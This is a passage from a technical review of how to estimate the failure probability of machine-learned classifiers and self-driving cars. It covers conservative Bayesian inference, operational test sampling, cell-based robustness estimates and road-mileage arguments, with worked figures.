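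A specification states what conventional software should do with untested inputs, which helps an assessor reason about them. For a classifier, the training data largely replace the specification, and Zhao, Banks and colleagues describe a data set as at best an incomplete description of the problem. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. It would have scored well on a test set from the same clinics, because the images would have had the same marks. A prior based on that score would be badly wrong for patients whom doctors had not yet examined.

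Balanced data sets weaken the test evidence further. If a classifier passes 3,000 tests spread evenly over ten categories, but one category makes up 60% of use, Bishop and Povyakalo's formula raises the 95% bound on its pfd from 0.001 to 0.006.

An assessor who has seen many similar classifiers might still be able to justify 95% confidence that a new one has a pfd of at most 0.02. For a target of 0.05, CBI then needs 54 failure-free tests for 99% confidence, compared with 89 under a uniform prior. For a target of 0.001, the same prior confidence doesn't help, because CBI requires the engineering goal, here 0.02, to be stricter than the target. The statements that assessors can justify for learned models tend to concern failure probabilities well above those that a safety case needs.

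### Starting from a prior that expresses ignorance

An assessor without a good prior could use the uniform prior or Beta(½, ½) and rely mainly on the test data. This works well for classifiers that fail often. After ten failures in 1,000 tests, the two priors give nearly the same estimate, so the method is adequate for failure-probability targets of 0.01 and above if the assessor has at least 1,000 representative images.

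Zhao, Banks and colleagues warn that when there are few or no errors, both priors can make the result dangerously optimistic because they add assumptions the assessor has no grounds for.

As with the web services, dividing the input space makes the choice of prior matter much more. ImageNet has 50,000 test images, 50 for each category. If a classifier got them all right, a single uniform prior would give a mean pfd of 0.00002. A separate uniform prior for each category would give 1/52, or 0.019, nearly a thousand times as much.

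### Collecting enough data to outweigh the prior

More data will eventually make the prior irrelevant if the data include failures. A plan that requires failure-free tests is a poor choice for a classifier with known errors. If the target pfd is 0.001 and the true pfd is 0.0005, the classifier has only a 22% chance of passing 2,994 tests without an error.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends a power analysis for this situation. The tester assumes that the true failure probability is about half the target, then calculates how many random tests would probably be enough to demonstrate that the system meets the target. The last column of the next table shows this number, calculated with the standard formula for 95% confidence and an 80% chance that the demonstration succeeds.

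| Target pfd | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence (uniform prior) | Tests if errors are allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28 | about 180 |
| 0.01 | 298 | about 2,000 |
| 0.001 | 2,994 | about 20,000 |
| 0.0001 | 29,955 | about 200,000 |

In each row, the larger number of tests should produce about ten errors, enough to make the choice between the two ignorance priors unimportant.

Whether this is affordable depends mainly on the cost of a label. People can label traffic signs in seconds, so labelling 20,000 images is realistic. Li and colleagues give the example of a hospital that needs a biopsy to find out whether a scan shows a malignant tumour. In that case, even 2,000 labels may be too many. A target of 0.0001 would be expensive for almost any application, and each new version would need another round of testing, though the comparison of versions can reduce how much.

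The data also outweigh the prior only for the profile they came from. Testing a ResNet-50 on 50,000 ordinary images gives its pfd on such images to within about 0.004, but its pfd on heavily pixelated images is about 0.56 higher.

### Choosing which images to label

Operational sampling starts with a large collection of unlabelled images from actual use. The tester selects a small part of it, pays for labels and estimates the classifier's accuracy on the whole collection without a prior for the pfd. A good selection can give a more precise estimate than a random sample of the same size.

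Li and colleagues choose a subset of images for which the activity of the network's last hidden layer has nearly the same distribution as in the full collection. In 16 experiments with digits, road scenes and ImageNet, the variance of the estimate was between 0.38 and 0.71 times that of random sampling. On average, the tester needed about half as many labels. The saving was smallest, about 30%, for the most accurate classifier, which got 98.7% of its images right.

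Testing more of the images on which the network had low confidence reduced the variance for well-trained digit classifiers to between 0.20 and 0.38 of the random-sampling figure. With two digits' labels swapped in the training data, the variance was about three to four times that of random sampling. A tester who selects images in this way is therefore still relying on a prior belief that the network's confidence is lower on images it is likely to misclassify.

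Guerriero and colleagues deliberately look for failures. Their method, DeepEST, picks the first image at random. It then picks four out of five images using signs that the classifier may fail, such as low confidence or an image unlike the training data, and the rest at random. This makes failing images more likely to enter the sample, so the estimate gives each failure less weight the more likely it was to be selected. If the signs are misleading, the estimate loses precision but stays unbiased, whereas a wrong prior shifts a Bayesian estimate.

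The comparison of methods covered five classifiers, with 200 tests and 30 repetitions each. The DeepEST figures in the table are for the version that combines confidence with distance from the training data. Relative precision is the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of the other method, so a value above one is an improvement over random sampling.

| Classifier and data | True pfd | Failures found at random | Failures found by DeepEST | Relative precision of DeepEST | Relative precision of Li and colleagues' method |
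|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN5, digits | 0.010 | 1.9 | 11.9 | 7.9 | 0.9 |
| LeNet-5, digits | 0.013 | 2.8 | 24.1 | 16.8 | 2.5 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.064 | 12.6 | 24.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| CN12, CIFAR-10 | 0.193 | 37.9 | 70.8 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 0.295 | 57.3 | 108.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

DeepEST always found more failures than random sampling, which helps developers who want to improve the network. Its estimates were more precise for three classifiers and less precise for two. The version that used confidence alone found the most failures, 45 for CN5, but its estimates were less precise than random sampling's for all five classifiers. Li and colleagues' method performed much worse here than in their own experiments. With only 30 repetitions, a ratio between about one half and two could be due to chance, so the clearest gains are DeepEST's on handwritten digits.

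More recent work suggests that such gains depend heavily on the task. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, repeated this kind of comparison with 17 language models that classify program code. Only some of the findings from image classifiers held for these models, and the best method varied considerably between tasks and models. Measures of uncertainty were good at finding failures early, while measures based on the network's internal activity gave more dependable accuracy estimates. All but one of the models had an error rate above 24%, so the study provides little evidence about reliable systems.

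When the failure probability is low, a test sample may contain no failures. In 18 of 30 repetitions (60%) with a small random sample, Guerriero and colleagues found no errors by CN5 and estimated its accuracy at 100%. This is close to the 62% chance of seeing no errors in 50 tests when the pfd is 0.0095. The estimated variance is then also zero, and such an estimate is no basis for a safety claim.

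The tester needs an upper bound instead, and DeepEST can be worse than random sampling at providing one. Its random selections guarantee every failing image at least a fifth of its normal chance of entering the sample. If the remaining failures show none of the usual signs of trouble, their chance may be no higher than that. In the worst case, a failure-free run must therefore be five times as long as with random sampling, or about 15,000 tests for 95% confidence in a pfd below 0.001.

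Testers can also reduce the number of human labels they need by having an automatic judge label the results and people check only some of its labels. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses this method to estimate the probability of failures that testing has not yet revealed, correcting for the judge's mistakes. For a target of 0.1, this took 896 human labels on average, compared with 3,045 when people labelled everything, but the testers had to run more sessions. The guarantee requires every true failure to have some minimum chance of being checked by a person, much as DeepEST makes a fifth of its selections at random.

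Operational sampling is therefore most useful for pfd targets between about 0.01 and 0.1, where a few hundred labels normally include some failures. It might also reduce the number of labels needed to test against 0.001, if the signs of trouble are known to predict failures for that classifier. The size of the unlabelled collection also limits what testers can claim, because the collection is only a sample of future use. Even if they labelled all 10,000 images in a typical collection and found no errors, they could claim with 95% confidence only that the pfd is below 0.0003.

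## Image classifiers assessed cell by cell

Operational sampling saves labels by choosing carefully which images people look at, whereas Zhao, Huang and colleagues use each label many times. They divide the input space into small cells in which every image should have the same correct label, test the classifier on generated images inside each cell, and weight the results by the operational profile. Pietrantuono and colleagues weighted cells in the same way for web services, but with only four to six cells, compared with 62,500 in the simplest example here. Dong and colleagues later extended the method to robots. Both versions use classical estimates for the cells, so the assessor needs no prior for them, but the result can supply a prior for a later Bayesian estimate.

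### Robustness to the correct label

A classifier's astuteness in a cell is the share of demands there that it labels correctly, and its pfd in that cell is one minus its astuteness. In a cell of cat photographs, a classifier that answers "dog" to every image has a robustness of 1 but an astuteness of 0. If 10% of users' images show dogs, its overall pfd is 0.9.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues take the term "astuteness" from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020), which defines it more strictly. Under that stricter definition, an image counts towards astuteness only if the classifier correctly labels every point within a given distance of it. A classifier that mislabels 1% of the points around every image would have an astuteness of 0 by this definition and 0.99 by the graded one. The graded definition suits reliability better, since rare errors near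 an image should add only a little to the pfd.

### Cells smaller than the gap between classes

A cell can have a single correct label only if it is too small to contain images from two classes. Yang and colleagues measured how far apart the classes are in four image collections. They define the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

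| Data set | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Typical change in adversarial-example experiments |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The last two distance figures exclude a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. Yang and colleagues call data r-separated if its classes are at least 2r apart. They prove that a classifier that picks the nearest class is then correct at every point within r of every image.

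Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these distances, which come from finite collections, do not prove separation for all possible images. The smallest observed distance can only fall or stay the same as more images arrive. Zhao, Huang and colleagues suggest monitoring it and dividing the space again if it changes much.

Their main example is a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1. The two labels could stand for red and green traffic lights. The closest points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so the researchers divide the square into 250 × 250 square cells with sides of 0.004.

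### Estimating how often each cell occurs

Counting data points does not work when most cells contain none. Kernel density estimation instead places a smooth bump, often a bell curve, on each of the n data points X₁ to Xₙ and averages the bumps. In one dimension, the estimated density is

density at x = (1 / nh) × Σ K((x − Xⱼ) / h),

where K is the shape of the bump and h, the bandwidth, is its width. The weight of a small cell is roughly the density at its centre multiplied by its area.

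The data points need no labels, so an assessor can use records of ordinary operation and update the weights later without testing the cells again. But the records must represent actual use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues more generally that a public data set is only a proxy for a profile unless someone establishes how it relates to actual use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues assume that their data sets represent the profile, but acknowledge that this may not be true in practice.

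They chose a bandwidth of 0.2 by cross-validation, which compares candidates on data held back from the fit. This is 50 times the width of a cell, so the estimated density is nearly the same in neighbouring cells. If real demands included a cluster with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each direction, the smoothing would make the estimated density at its centre about 100 times too low.

The researchers find the variance of each weight by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the data and refitting the density. Because every refit uses the same bandwidth, the variance does not include the error from smoothing.

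The method needs far more data in high dimensions. For a smooth density in d dimensions, the mean squared error with an ordinary kernel falls no faster than n^(−4/(d + 4)). The next table shows how much more data it takes to halve that error.

| Dimensions | Increase in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 times |
| 8 | 8 times |
| 16 | 32 times |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 image) | more than 10^231 times |

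### Labelling the cells and sampling inside them

If all the labelled data points in a cell have the same label, the cell takes that label. If their labels differ, the cell crosses a boundary between classes, and the assessor cautiously sets its pfd to 1.

For an empty cell, the classifier labels randomly chosen points and the most common answer becomes the "correct" label. A classifier that is wrong at every point in such a cell therefore gets an estimated pfd of 0 there. If it is wrong at 90% of the points and there are two classes, the estimate is 0.1.

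Zhao, Huang and colleagues assume that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. This guarantees that the majority answer is correct when there are two classes, but not when there are ten. A ten-class classifier could be right 20% of the time, twice the rate of guessing, and give the same wrong answer the other 80%.

Once the cell has a label, the assessor draws points from it uniformly at random and records the share that the classifier gets wrong. Uniform sampling is used because inputs this similar are assumed to differ only by noise. Zhao, Huang and colleagues note that real variation, such as changes in lighting, may follow another distribution.

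If the classifier is correct on every sampled point in a cell, the estimated pfd and its variance are both zero, however few points the assessor drew. *Towards Precise Observations of Neural Model Robustness in Classification* (2024) uses an exact binomial test for local robustness, which could avoid this problem. After 1,000 correct answers, such a test gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.003 on the pfd.

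The image experiments estimate the probability of rare errors with multi-level splitting, which breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones. To estimate a probability of one in a million, the sampler might use six stages, with about a tenth of the points passing each one. At 1,000 points per stage, this takes 6,000 points, whereas simple sampling would need several million to find a few errors.

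### Combining the cells

Let cell i have mean weight wᵢ with variance uᵢ, and mean pfd mᵢ with variance vᵢ. The mean overall pfd is Σ wᵢmᵢ. If all the weights and cell pfds are independent, its variance is

Σ (mᵢ²uᵢ + wᵢ²vᵢ + uᵢvᵢ).

The weights cannot all be independent, because they sum to one. Suppose the weights of two cells follow a Dirichlet(90, 10) distribution, with means of 0.9 and 0.1, and both cells have a pfd of exactly 0.05. The overall pfd is then 0.05 however customers divide their use, so its standard deviation is zero, but the independence formula gives 0.0021. With Dirichlet weights, this formula never underestimates the variance.

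Kernel density estimation creates the opposite problem, because neighbouring cells get their weights from the same wide kernels and those weights rise and fall together. In the Siemens example, the average cell pfd of 0.0030 is equivalent to about 186 cells that always fail. If those cells were side by side and their weights always rose and fell by the same amount, the standard deviation of their combined weight would be √186, or about 14, times what it would be if the weights were independent. Misclassifications tend to cluster near the boundary between the classes, so the formula probably understates the variance here.

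Dong and colleagues also treat the cell pfds as independent, which they admit is hard to justify. They say they do so largely to keep the mathematics tractable. Errors from random sampling are independent if the assessor samples each cell separately, but labelling errors are not, because a classifier that is wrong throughout a region will vote for the wrong label in the empty cells there.

### Results for the two-dimensional examples

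Zhao, Huang and colleagues tested the method on the Siemens data and on two artificial data sets, one sparse and one dense.

| Data | Test error | Unweighted average of cell pfds | Estimated pfd | Published 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.00489 | 0.00490 |
| Sparse | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.00829 | 0.00832 |
| Dense | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.00525 | 0.00525 |

The Siemens estimate is higher than the unweighted average because the data are densest near the boundary, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes.

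The published upper bounds are extremely close to the estimates. The method adds 1.96 standard deviations to the mean, and the paper lists variances of 0.000004, 0.000014 and 0.000002, which would give bounds of 0.0088, 0.0156 and 0.0080. The published bounds are consistent with the method only if the listed figures are standard deviations. Dong and colleagues reprint the same figures, so their later paper does not resolve the discrepancy.

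The figures are more plausibly standard deviations than variances. In the Siemens example, a variance of 0.000004 would mean a standard deviation of 0.002, but sampling would contribute only about 0.0003, even with one sampled point per cell. Uncertainty about usage could account for the difference only if each weight were uncertain by several times its own size.

For the Siemens and sparse data, the test error is far above both versions of the bound. This is a serious problem because the method assumes that the test points come from the operational profile, and if they do, the test error estimates the same pfd. In the sparse example, even with only 100 test points, the chance of eight errors would be about two in a million if the true pfd were 0.0083.

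Zhao, Huang and colleagues interpret the low cell average as a sign that the classifier is robust, but it could also result from how the cells are labelled. The sparse classifier misclassified 0.4% of its training points and 8% of its test points. If the method labels most cells from training points, which the classifier has already learned, or from the classifier's own votes, it will miss many errors that a labelled test set reveals. An assessor should therefore not prefer the lower estimate just because it comes from more generated tests.

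### Compromises for images

The space of possible images has far too many cells to test them all. Zhao, Huang and colleagues therefore use a variational auto-encoder, a network that learns to compress each image into a few numbers and reconstruct it. They compress MNIST images to eight numbers and CIFAR-10 images to 16, estimate the profile in the compressed space, and test only the cells with the highest estimated weights. For each of these cells, they average the classifier's error rate over small regions of pixel space around many corresponding images.

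| Data | Test error | Cells tested | Unweighted average of cell pfds | Estimated pfd | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0235 | 170,000 | 0.1066 | 0.0365 | about 20 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0853 | 23,000 | 0.2381 | 0.2344 | about 43 hours |

The researchers calculated no variance for these estimates, so there are no confidence bounds.

The tested cells may also cover very little of actual use. Training an auto-encoder of this kind pushes the compressed data towards a standard normal distribution. If the eight numbers representing each MNIST image followed it exactly, the 170,000 most probable cells, each 0.1 wide, would receive only about a millionth of all demands. Zhao, Huang and colleagues suggest choosing enough cells to cover, say, 99% of use, then giving the rest either a pfd of 1 or the average pfd of the tested cells. With so little coverage, using the more cautious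 value of 1 would make the overall pfd almost 1.

Compression may not preserve the gap between classes either. The closest MNIST images with different labels are 0.1003 apart in the compressed space. For 70,000 randomly labelled points drawn from an eight-dimensional standard normal distribution, the smallest such distance would be about 0.12, so the measured gap is not evidence that the compressed classes are separate.

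For CIFAR-10, the estimated pfd of 0.2344 is nearly three times the test error of 0.0853. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of the test error is only 0.0028, so 0.2344 cannot be the pfd for images like those in the test set. It is better understood as the pfd for images with random noise added. The estimate is useful if the camera in service produces similar noise, but too pessimistic otherwise.

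### Sampling images instead of ranking cells

Dong and colleagues replace the most probable cells with a random sample of regions, each centred on the auto-encoder's reconstruction of an image from the data set. They take a weighted average of the regions' error rates and calculate a variance from the differences between regions, treating the errors in each region's weight and pfd as negligible.

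The new estimate appears to count usage twice. If the data set represents the operational profile, a random selection from it already contains more of the common images, and Dong and colleagues then weight each image by its estimated density as well. Suppose 100 images come from two cells of equal size, 90 from one with a pfd of 0.001 and 10 from one with a pfd of 0.05. Averaging the pfd over the 100 images gives the correct overall value of 0.0059. Weighting each image by density as well gives 0.0016.

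Dong and colleagues also report the unweighted average, which they describe as the pfd under uniform usage. For MNIST, it is much higher than their weighted estimate. If the data represent actual use, the unweighted average is the better estimate of the pfd with noise.

Dong and colleagues base the size of the regions on the separation between classes. Within a region, each value in an MNIST image can change by up to 0.3 and each value in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 0.1, both about three times the usual change in adversarial-example experiments. Class separation indicates how large a region can be before its label becomes doubtful, but not how much real images vary.

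Dong and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 network on images altered to make it fail, a technique called adversarial training. Its test error rose from 0.0854 to 0.1628 while its estimated pfd fell, so which network looks more reliable depends on the measure. A user with unaltered images would probably be better off with the original network.

### An underwater vehicle

Dong and colleagues also show how a reliability estimate for a classifier could support a safety case for a whole robot. They simulate an underwater vehicle in a water tank, where it follows a planned route, inspects equipment and docks by itself. A neural network called YOLOv3 must recognise six kinds of object in the camera images, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the cage where the vehicle docks.

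The safety analysis starts with a structured search for hazards, in which engineers ask what would happen if each signal in the system were late, missing or wrong. A wrong label from the object detector could cause erratic navigation, a collision or a failed inspection. The engineers then build a fault tree, a diagram that connects component failures to an accident through "and" and "or" conditions. Given an acceptable probability for the accident, they can work backwards to a required pfd for the classifier.

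Dong and colleagues suggest basing the acceptable probability on the record of human divers and remote operators, but note that little such data may exist. The case therefore demonstrates the procedure but does not show that the vehicle meets a justified target.

The estimate of the classifier's pfd uses images compressed from 196,608 values to eight each. It leaves out images with more than one labelled object, which simplifies the estimate but also excludes scenes a real inspection might include. Adversarial training lowers the vehicle's estimated pfd, as it did for CIFAR-10.

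An assessor also has to convert the pfd per image into a risk per mission. Suppose the camera takes 500 images of a pipe and the pfd is 0.01. If errors are independent, the vehicle will almost certainly mislabel at least one image, but a majority vote will identify the pipe correctly. If the images are so similar that all succeed or fail together, there is a 1% chance that the vehicle never recognises the pipe. The reliability model assumes that successive inputs are independent, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

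The researchers also tested a physical ground vehicle that recognises five traffic signs. Adversarial training reduced its average precision on test images from 0.99 to 0.80 overall, and to 0.52 for the one-way sign. Average precision accounts for both missed objects and false detections. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness and make the vehicle less reliable.

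### Turning robustness evidence into a prior

Zhao, Banks and colleagues proposed using verified robustness as partial prior knowledge for conservative Bayesian inference (CBI). Zhao, Huang and colleagues present their cell-based estimate as another source of this prior knowledge.

Taken at face value, the Siemens result would justify 97.5% confidence in a pfd of at most 0.0049. CBI would then need 182 failure-free tests to reach 99% confidence in a pfd of at most 0.01, compared with 458 under a uniform prior. If the assessor reduced the starting confidence to 80% to allow for doubts about the labels and the profile, the requirement would rise to 625 tests. That is more than the uniform prior requires, so the robustness evidence saves testing only if the assessor has strong grounds to trust the method that produced it.

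For the Siemens classifier, even 80% looks hard to defend, because the test error of 0.0180 is above the target. The assessor also needs new tests for the Bayesian update, since reusing the data used to label the cells would count the same evidence twice.

Formal verification could replace random sampling within a cell. If a tool proves that the classifier is correct in part of the cell, the assessor can count the rest as failures. But in an image with 3,072 values, a verified region that spans 99% of the cell's width in every dimension fills only about 4 × 10^−14 of the cell's volume. Counting the rest as failures would give almost every cell a pfd close to 1, even where the classifier is highly robust.

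Confidence in the verification also needs support. Zhao, Banks and colleagues suggest basing it on expert judgement and records of how often verification tools have been wrong, and call combining the two rigorously an open challenge. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) applied CBI to a classifier with two possible outputs. Its priors also rest on evidence from before operation, but they cover two unknown quantities jointly instead of a single pfd.

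### Attempts to make the method scale

Later researchers have concentrated on estimating robustness more efficiently. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid dividing the pixel space. They describe meaningful inputs with probabilistic programs, which generate random examples by stated rules, and combine multi-level splitting with regression to reduce computing time. To estimate reliability, an assessor would still have to show that the generated examples match the operational profile.

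*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) warns that approximations in existing methods can miss important adversarial examples and overstate robustness. There is no standard way to check how often this happens. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, reviews 15 papers on estimating the probability of such errors and finds no benchmark for comparing their methods. Nearly all of the papers study image classification.

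Zhao's overall measure of robustness also doesn't use the correct label. It averages the probability that a small change to an image leaves the classifier's answer unchanged, so a classifier that always answers "dog" would get a perfect score. An assessor who uses one of the faster estimators in the cell-based method must therefore compare the classifier's answers with the correct label instead of with its original answer.

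Another open question in the review is how to account for uncertainty about individual regions in a claim about the whole system. Tunctürk and colleagues instead reduce the number of regions. For language models, they divide demands into a few subdomains by features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task and the available evidence. Each subdomain can then contain enough real test results to estimate its pfd directly, but its demands must be similar enough in difficulty for one pfd to describe them all.

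## Autonomous vehicles judged from road miles

Dong and colleagues estimated the reliability of one component, a robot's object detector. Assessors of self-driving cars more often judge the whole vehicle by its record on public roads. They treat each mile as one demand, which the vehicle fails if the event being assessed, such as a crash or a death, happens during that mile. The pfd is then the probability of that event per mile.

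Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made this approach well known with *Driving to Safety* (2016). They asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers.

### The distance a safety claim requires

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A vehicle with exactly this rate has a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock's classical calculation therefore requires that many fatality-free miles for 95% confidence that a vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior gives the same requirement to within one mile.

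Less serious events are more common, so supporting a claim about their rate takes less driving. Kalra and Paddock put reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles, which reduces the requirement to 3.9 million injury-free miles.

The American operator Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads by 2020. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found that its cars with nobody at the wheel had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

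A record of that length provides much less evidence about deaths than about injuries. At human drivers' fatality rate, 56.7 million miles would produce 0.6 deaths on average, with a 54% chance of none. The injury results apply to deaths only if about the same share of crashes is fatal for software as for human drivers, but software may crash in ways that people seldom do.

### Prior confidence in place of miles

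*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to Kalra and Paddock's question. Before road testing starts, an assessor states a confidence t that the vehicle meets an engineering goal, which in the main example is a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers. The assessor also sets a lower limit on the death rate of one per 10^15 miles, because a tyre or an engine can fail on a motorway even if the software is perfect.

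With no deaths on the record, the worst prior is the same two-point distribution as for a trip system. These are the distances for 95% confidence that the vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers:

| Prior confidence in the engineering goal | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 69 million |
| 0.5 | 273 million |
| 0.1 | 476 million |

An assessor who starts out 50% confident that the vehicle matches human drivers needs almost as many miles without a death as the classical 275 million. One who starts out 90% confident needs a quarter of the classical figure. After 56.7 million miles without a death, the first assessor would be 65% confident and the second 94%.

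Road testing is more practical for vehicles with weaker requirements. If a farm or factory vehicle had the same numerical goal and target as the trip system, but measured per mile, it would need only 830 failure-free miles at 90% prior confidence.

All these results assume that miles are independent and that neither the vehicle nor its surroundings change. Salako and Zhao note that a sudden change in driving conditions can cause several mistakes in a row, which is a reason to doubt independence. Operators also update their software during testing, so the vehicle does change. Zhao, Salako and colleagues defend a constant rate as a first approximation, arguing that a separate safety system might keep the overall rate steady while the learned parts change.

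### After a fatal crash

Earlier CBI theorems covered only records without failures. Zhao, Salako and colleagues extend the method to records with a few failures. They imagine a company that blames a death on bad luck and asks to continue testing.

If the death happens after 69 million miles, an assessor with a uniform prior would require 435 million miles in total, up from 275 million. The CBI assessor with 90% confidence in the engineering goal would require about 1.56 billion, up from 69 million.

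The jump comes from a change in the worst prior. Before the death, the worst prior puts the 90% probability exactly at the engineering goal, since a vehicle at the goal is more likely to have a death than any safer one. After the death, it puts the 90% at the lower limit. A vehicle that averages one death in 10^15 miles would almost never have a death on its record, so the crash is strong evidence against the vehicle being that safe.

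The lower limit made no difference to the failure-free result, but it matters a great deal when failures occur. If the assessor could justify a limit of one death per 100 billion miles, the required distance would fall from 1.56 billion miles to about 710 million. An assessor who expects any failures should therefore put effort into justifying this limit, even though it looks like a technicality before testing.

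The gap between the mileage required with a uniform prior and with conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) widens as deaths increase. After 43 deaths, claiming a death rate 20% below the human one requires 6.4 billion miles with the uniform prior and 79 billion with CBI. Zhao, Salako and colleagues argue that the larger figure serves public safety because it contains no hidden optimistic assumptions. Both distances are far beyond any test programme, though a large fleet in service could eventually cover the smaller one.

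### Grounds for confidence in a learned driver

The reduction from 275 million to 69 million miles depends on 90% confidence that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than a human driver. A network's test results cannot support a claim that strong, for the same reasons that apply to image classifiers. Zhao, Salako and colleagues look for support in the safety monitors that manufacturers add to do simple jobs, such as bringing the car to a safe stop. Engineers might build these monitors without machine learning and verify them by conventional methods.

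The assessor could then ask what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to have no safety faults after long use. Simulated driving without failures could add to the assessor's confidence that the vehicle has no such faults, if the assessor has reason to trust the simulator.

A verified monitor helps only when it detects the danger, and a proof that the stopping routine works correctly doesn't show what share of dangerous situations will trigger it. If the learned driver alone would cause a death every 10 million miles, a monitor that prevented 99% of these deaths would leave one per billion miles, about nine times the engineering goal. To meet the goal, it would have to prevent about 99.9% of them.

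The monitor may also fail in the same situations as the driver. Heavy fog, for example, could blind both the main cameras and the monitor's sensors. Zhao, Banks and colleagues point out that a hard demand is likely to make both channels of a two-channel system fail, and they call how to divide a reliability target between such channels an open problem.

Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, is more pessimistic about current technology. He cites studies in which object detectors succeeded only about 80% of the time and others in which safety monitors were far from perfect. A missed object in one camera frame may not cause a crash, so the 80% does not convert directly into a rate per mile. Still, it is hard to see what would currently justify 90% confidence that the engineering goal has been met, and at 50% confidence the argument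 loses nearly all its advantage.

### A new version or a new city

Operators rarely keep one version on the same roads for 69 million miles. One way to account for updates is to extrapolate a trend. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, when a human driver takes over. According to the 2020 paper, such predictions are useful for planning but unsuitable as a basis for safety decisions. Many take-overs would not have ended in a crash, so deaths need not fall at the same rate as take-overs.

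An improvement argument instead carries confidence from an old situation A to a new one B. A and B can be two versions of the software or two cities. The assessor has confidence t that the vehicle meets the engineering goal e in A, and confidence u that its death rate in B is no higher than in A. After a fatality-free miles in A and b in B, the worst-case confidence that the rate in B is at most p is

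G / (G + H + J), where

G = (u + t − 1) × (1 − e)^(a + b)

H = (1 − t) × (1 − p)^(a + b)

J = (1 − u) × (1 − l)^a × (1 − p)^b

and l is the lower limit on the rate.

G represents a vehicle that meets the goal in both places, and H represents one that just misses the target in both. J represents a vehicle that is almost perfect in A but just misses the target in B, which is the greatest danger for this argument. If u + t is 1 or less, the worst-case confidence is zero no matter how many miles are driven.

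If the assessor is certain that B is no worse, J disappears and miles in A count fully as miles in B. The next table assumes a little doubt and the same 90% confidence in the engineering goal for A. It lists the fatality-free miles needed in B for 95% confidence that the vehicles match human drivers there.

| Fatality-free miles in A | Miles needed in B if u = 0.99 | Miles needed in B if u = 0.8 |
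|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 million | 194 million |
| 69 million | 19 million | 177 million |
| 275 million | 0 | 162 million |
| 10 billion | 0 | 258 million |
| 20 billion | 59 million | 359 million |

More driving in A helps at first but eventually hurts, because billions of miles without a death suggest that the vehicle performs much better in A than the engineering goal requires. In the worst case, this supports J, where the vehicle's excellent record in A is unrelated to its performance in B.

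With u = 0.8, the vehicle needs far more miles in B than the 69 million that were enough in A, even though A's record seems favourable. Zhao, Salako and colleagues explain that the assessor of A was 90% confident that the vehicle met the goal, while the assessor of B has only a comparison with A. If the same 90% confidence is justified directly for B, the assessor can start from that figure.

The argument therefore depends mainly on u. For a software update, 99% is a strong claim, because retraining a network can introduce new errors even when its overall accuracy stays the same. The claim would be easier to defend if the company changed only a small, conventional part of the program. For a new city, the assessor has to compare everything that affects risk, including weather, road works and traffic. A summer record may not support the same confidence about the following winter.

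### Pooled miles and a rare condition

An operator that argues from city A to city B at least treats the move as a change. If it adds all its miles together instead, the estimate may not reflect that change. Suppose a company tests its cars for 10 million miles in a warm city and aims for fewer than two injury crashes per million miles.

| Condition | Miles | Injury crashes | Crashes per million miles |
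|---|---|---|---|
| Dry or wet roads | 9.9 million | 10 | 1.0 |
| Snow and ice | 0.1 million | 2 | 20 |
| All miles pooled | 10 million | 12 | 1.2 |

With a uniform prior, the pooled record gives 95% confidence in a rate below 1.94 per million, so the company meets its target. It then moves the service to a colder city where 20% of miles are on snow and ice. If the rates within each condition stay the same, the overall rate becomes

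0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8 crashes per million miles,

which is four times the pooled figure, as the profile-error identity predicts.

The pooled estimate is slow to reveal the problem. The first million miles in the new city would produce about five crashes, bringing the total to 17 in 11 million miles, or 1.5 per million. That is still under the target, although the rate in the new city is more than twice the target.

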